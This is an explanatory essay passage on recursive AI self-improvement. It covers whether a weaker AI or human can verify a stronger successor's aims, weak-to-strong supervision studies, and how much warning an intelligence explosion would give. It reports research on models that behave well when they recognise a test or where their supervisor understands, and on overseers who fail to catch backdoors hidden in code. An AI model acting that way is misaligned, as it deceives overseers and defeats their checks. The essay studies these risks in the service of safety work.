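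OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Developers would have to write it whether the AI is a weak designer or a strong one, so a wrong guess about the takeoff point would matter less. However, the documentation is only as good as the developer's ability to check the model.

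### Checking a more capable successor

A designer may be able to measure how well its successor solves problems but not tell whether it has the intended aims. A successor with different aims could behave well whenever it recognised a test, and a weaker designer might not understand the reasons for its behaviour at other times. OpenAI's Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested and current auditing methods to become less reliable. Anthropic doesn't currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build the next models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

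Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied part of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves, so they let a small model stand in for the people. The small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. A larger model learned from these labels. Burns and colleagues compared it with a copy that had learned from correct answers, and calculated

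gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the larger model gets 90 per cent after training on correct answers. If the larger model instead gets 75 per cent after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

The larger models usually did better than their supervisors. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, ordinary training typically recovered about half of the gap. Training GPT-4 to favour its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels raised this to nearly 80 per cent. But ordinary training recovered only about a tenth when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This is discouraging because that task was the closest of them all to learning what people want.

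GPT-4 already had most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a weak designer can bring out abilities its successor already has, but it isn't evidence about what happens if the successor has aims of its own. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models might be better at imitating their supervisors' mistakes.

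In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2024), Wenkai Yang and colleagues gave a model a second objective that competed with the one its smaller supervisor was teaching. The larger model tended to behave well in cases the supervisor understood and badly in others. This got worse as the difference in ability grew, and putting a medium-sized model between the two helped only somewhat. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that a larger model gains more from a weak supervisor that knows different things, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. This is a problem for an AI that checks a successor trained in much the same way as itself.

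*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes several games in which weaker models oversaw stronger ones. If the stronger model were 400 rating points ahead, the overseer would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debates, but only 10 per cent of the time when it had to spot a backdoor hidden in code. In chess, a lead of that size means the stronger side scores about ten times as much as the weaker side. Checking a successor's programs is more like finding the backdoor than judging a debate.

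Better methods may help. Anthropic's agents closed nearly all of the gap between weak and strong models in 2026, though their solution didn't transfer cleanly to larger models. A designer can also make each successor only slightly more capable than itself, but this takes more generations. If each designer has a 99 per cent chance of passing on the intended aims, they have a 92 per cent chance of surviving eight generations and a 57 per cent chance of surviving the 56 generations it took to reach a hundred times human ability in the earlier example. These figures hold only if nobody corrects a mistake later. People could correct some of the early mistakes, because they would still be better designers than the systems they were checking.

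### How much warning there would be

An intelligence explosion that starts below human level might be hard to notice. A system with obvious weaknesses doesn't look like the beginning of one, and the size of the first gain is weak evidence of whether later gains will shrink.

Even a company looking for acceleration can miss it. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had happened before. As Zinner points out, by the time benchmarks reveal faster progress, the research behind it is finished.

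METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated that the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's later estimate, based on a year of faster progress, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it cannot show in which month the pace doubled.

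Outsiders have even less evidence. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Well-informed people had also expected less acceleration; the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. An outside assessment can therefore be out of date before it is published.

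On the other hand, starting lower means more steps before AI becomes superhuman. The eight generations in the earlier example would take two years at three months each, though only eight months at one month each. During that time, people could study the systems, learn how they fail and fix problems before their successors inherit them. Christiano's argument that somewhat useful AI will come before very useful AI also suggests there will be such a period.

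Events in 2026 give this view some support. Most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people using AI as a research assistant, and METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic, METR and the public were discussing self-improvement before any company had reported a model that could build a better successor on its own.

But early steps are useful as a warning only to people who can see them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most of this research happens inside the companies, and that evaluators with more access get a clearer picture. Anthropic nevertheless redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes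 of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's use of forecasts could provide an earlier warning, but it could also cause a false alarm if the expected acceleration never comes. Outsiders can't yet judge how large that risk is because, as Zinner notes, the filing doesn't mention specific models or include a figure or date for the acceleration.
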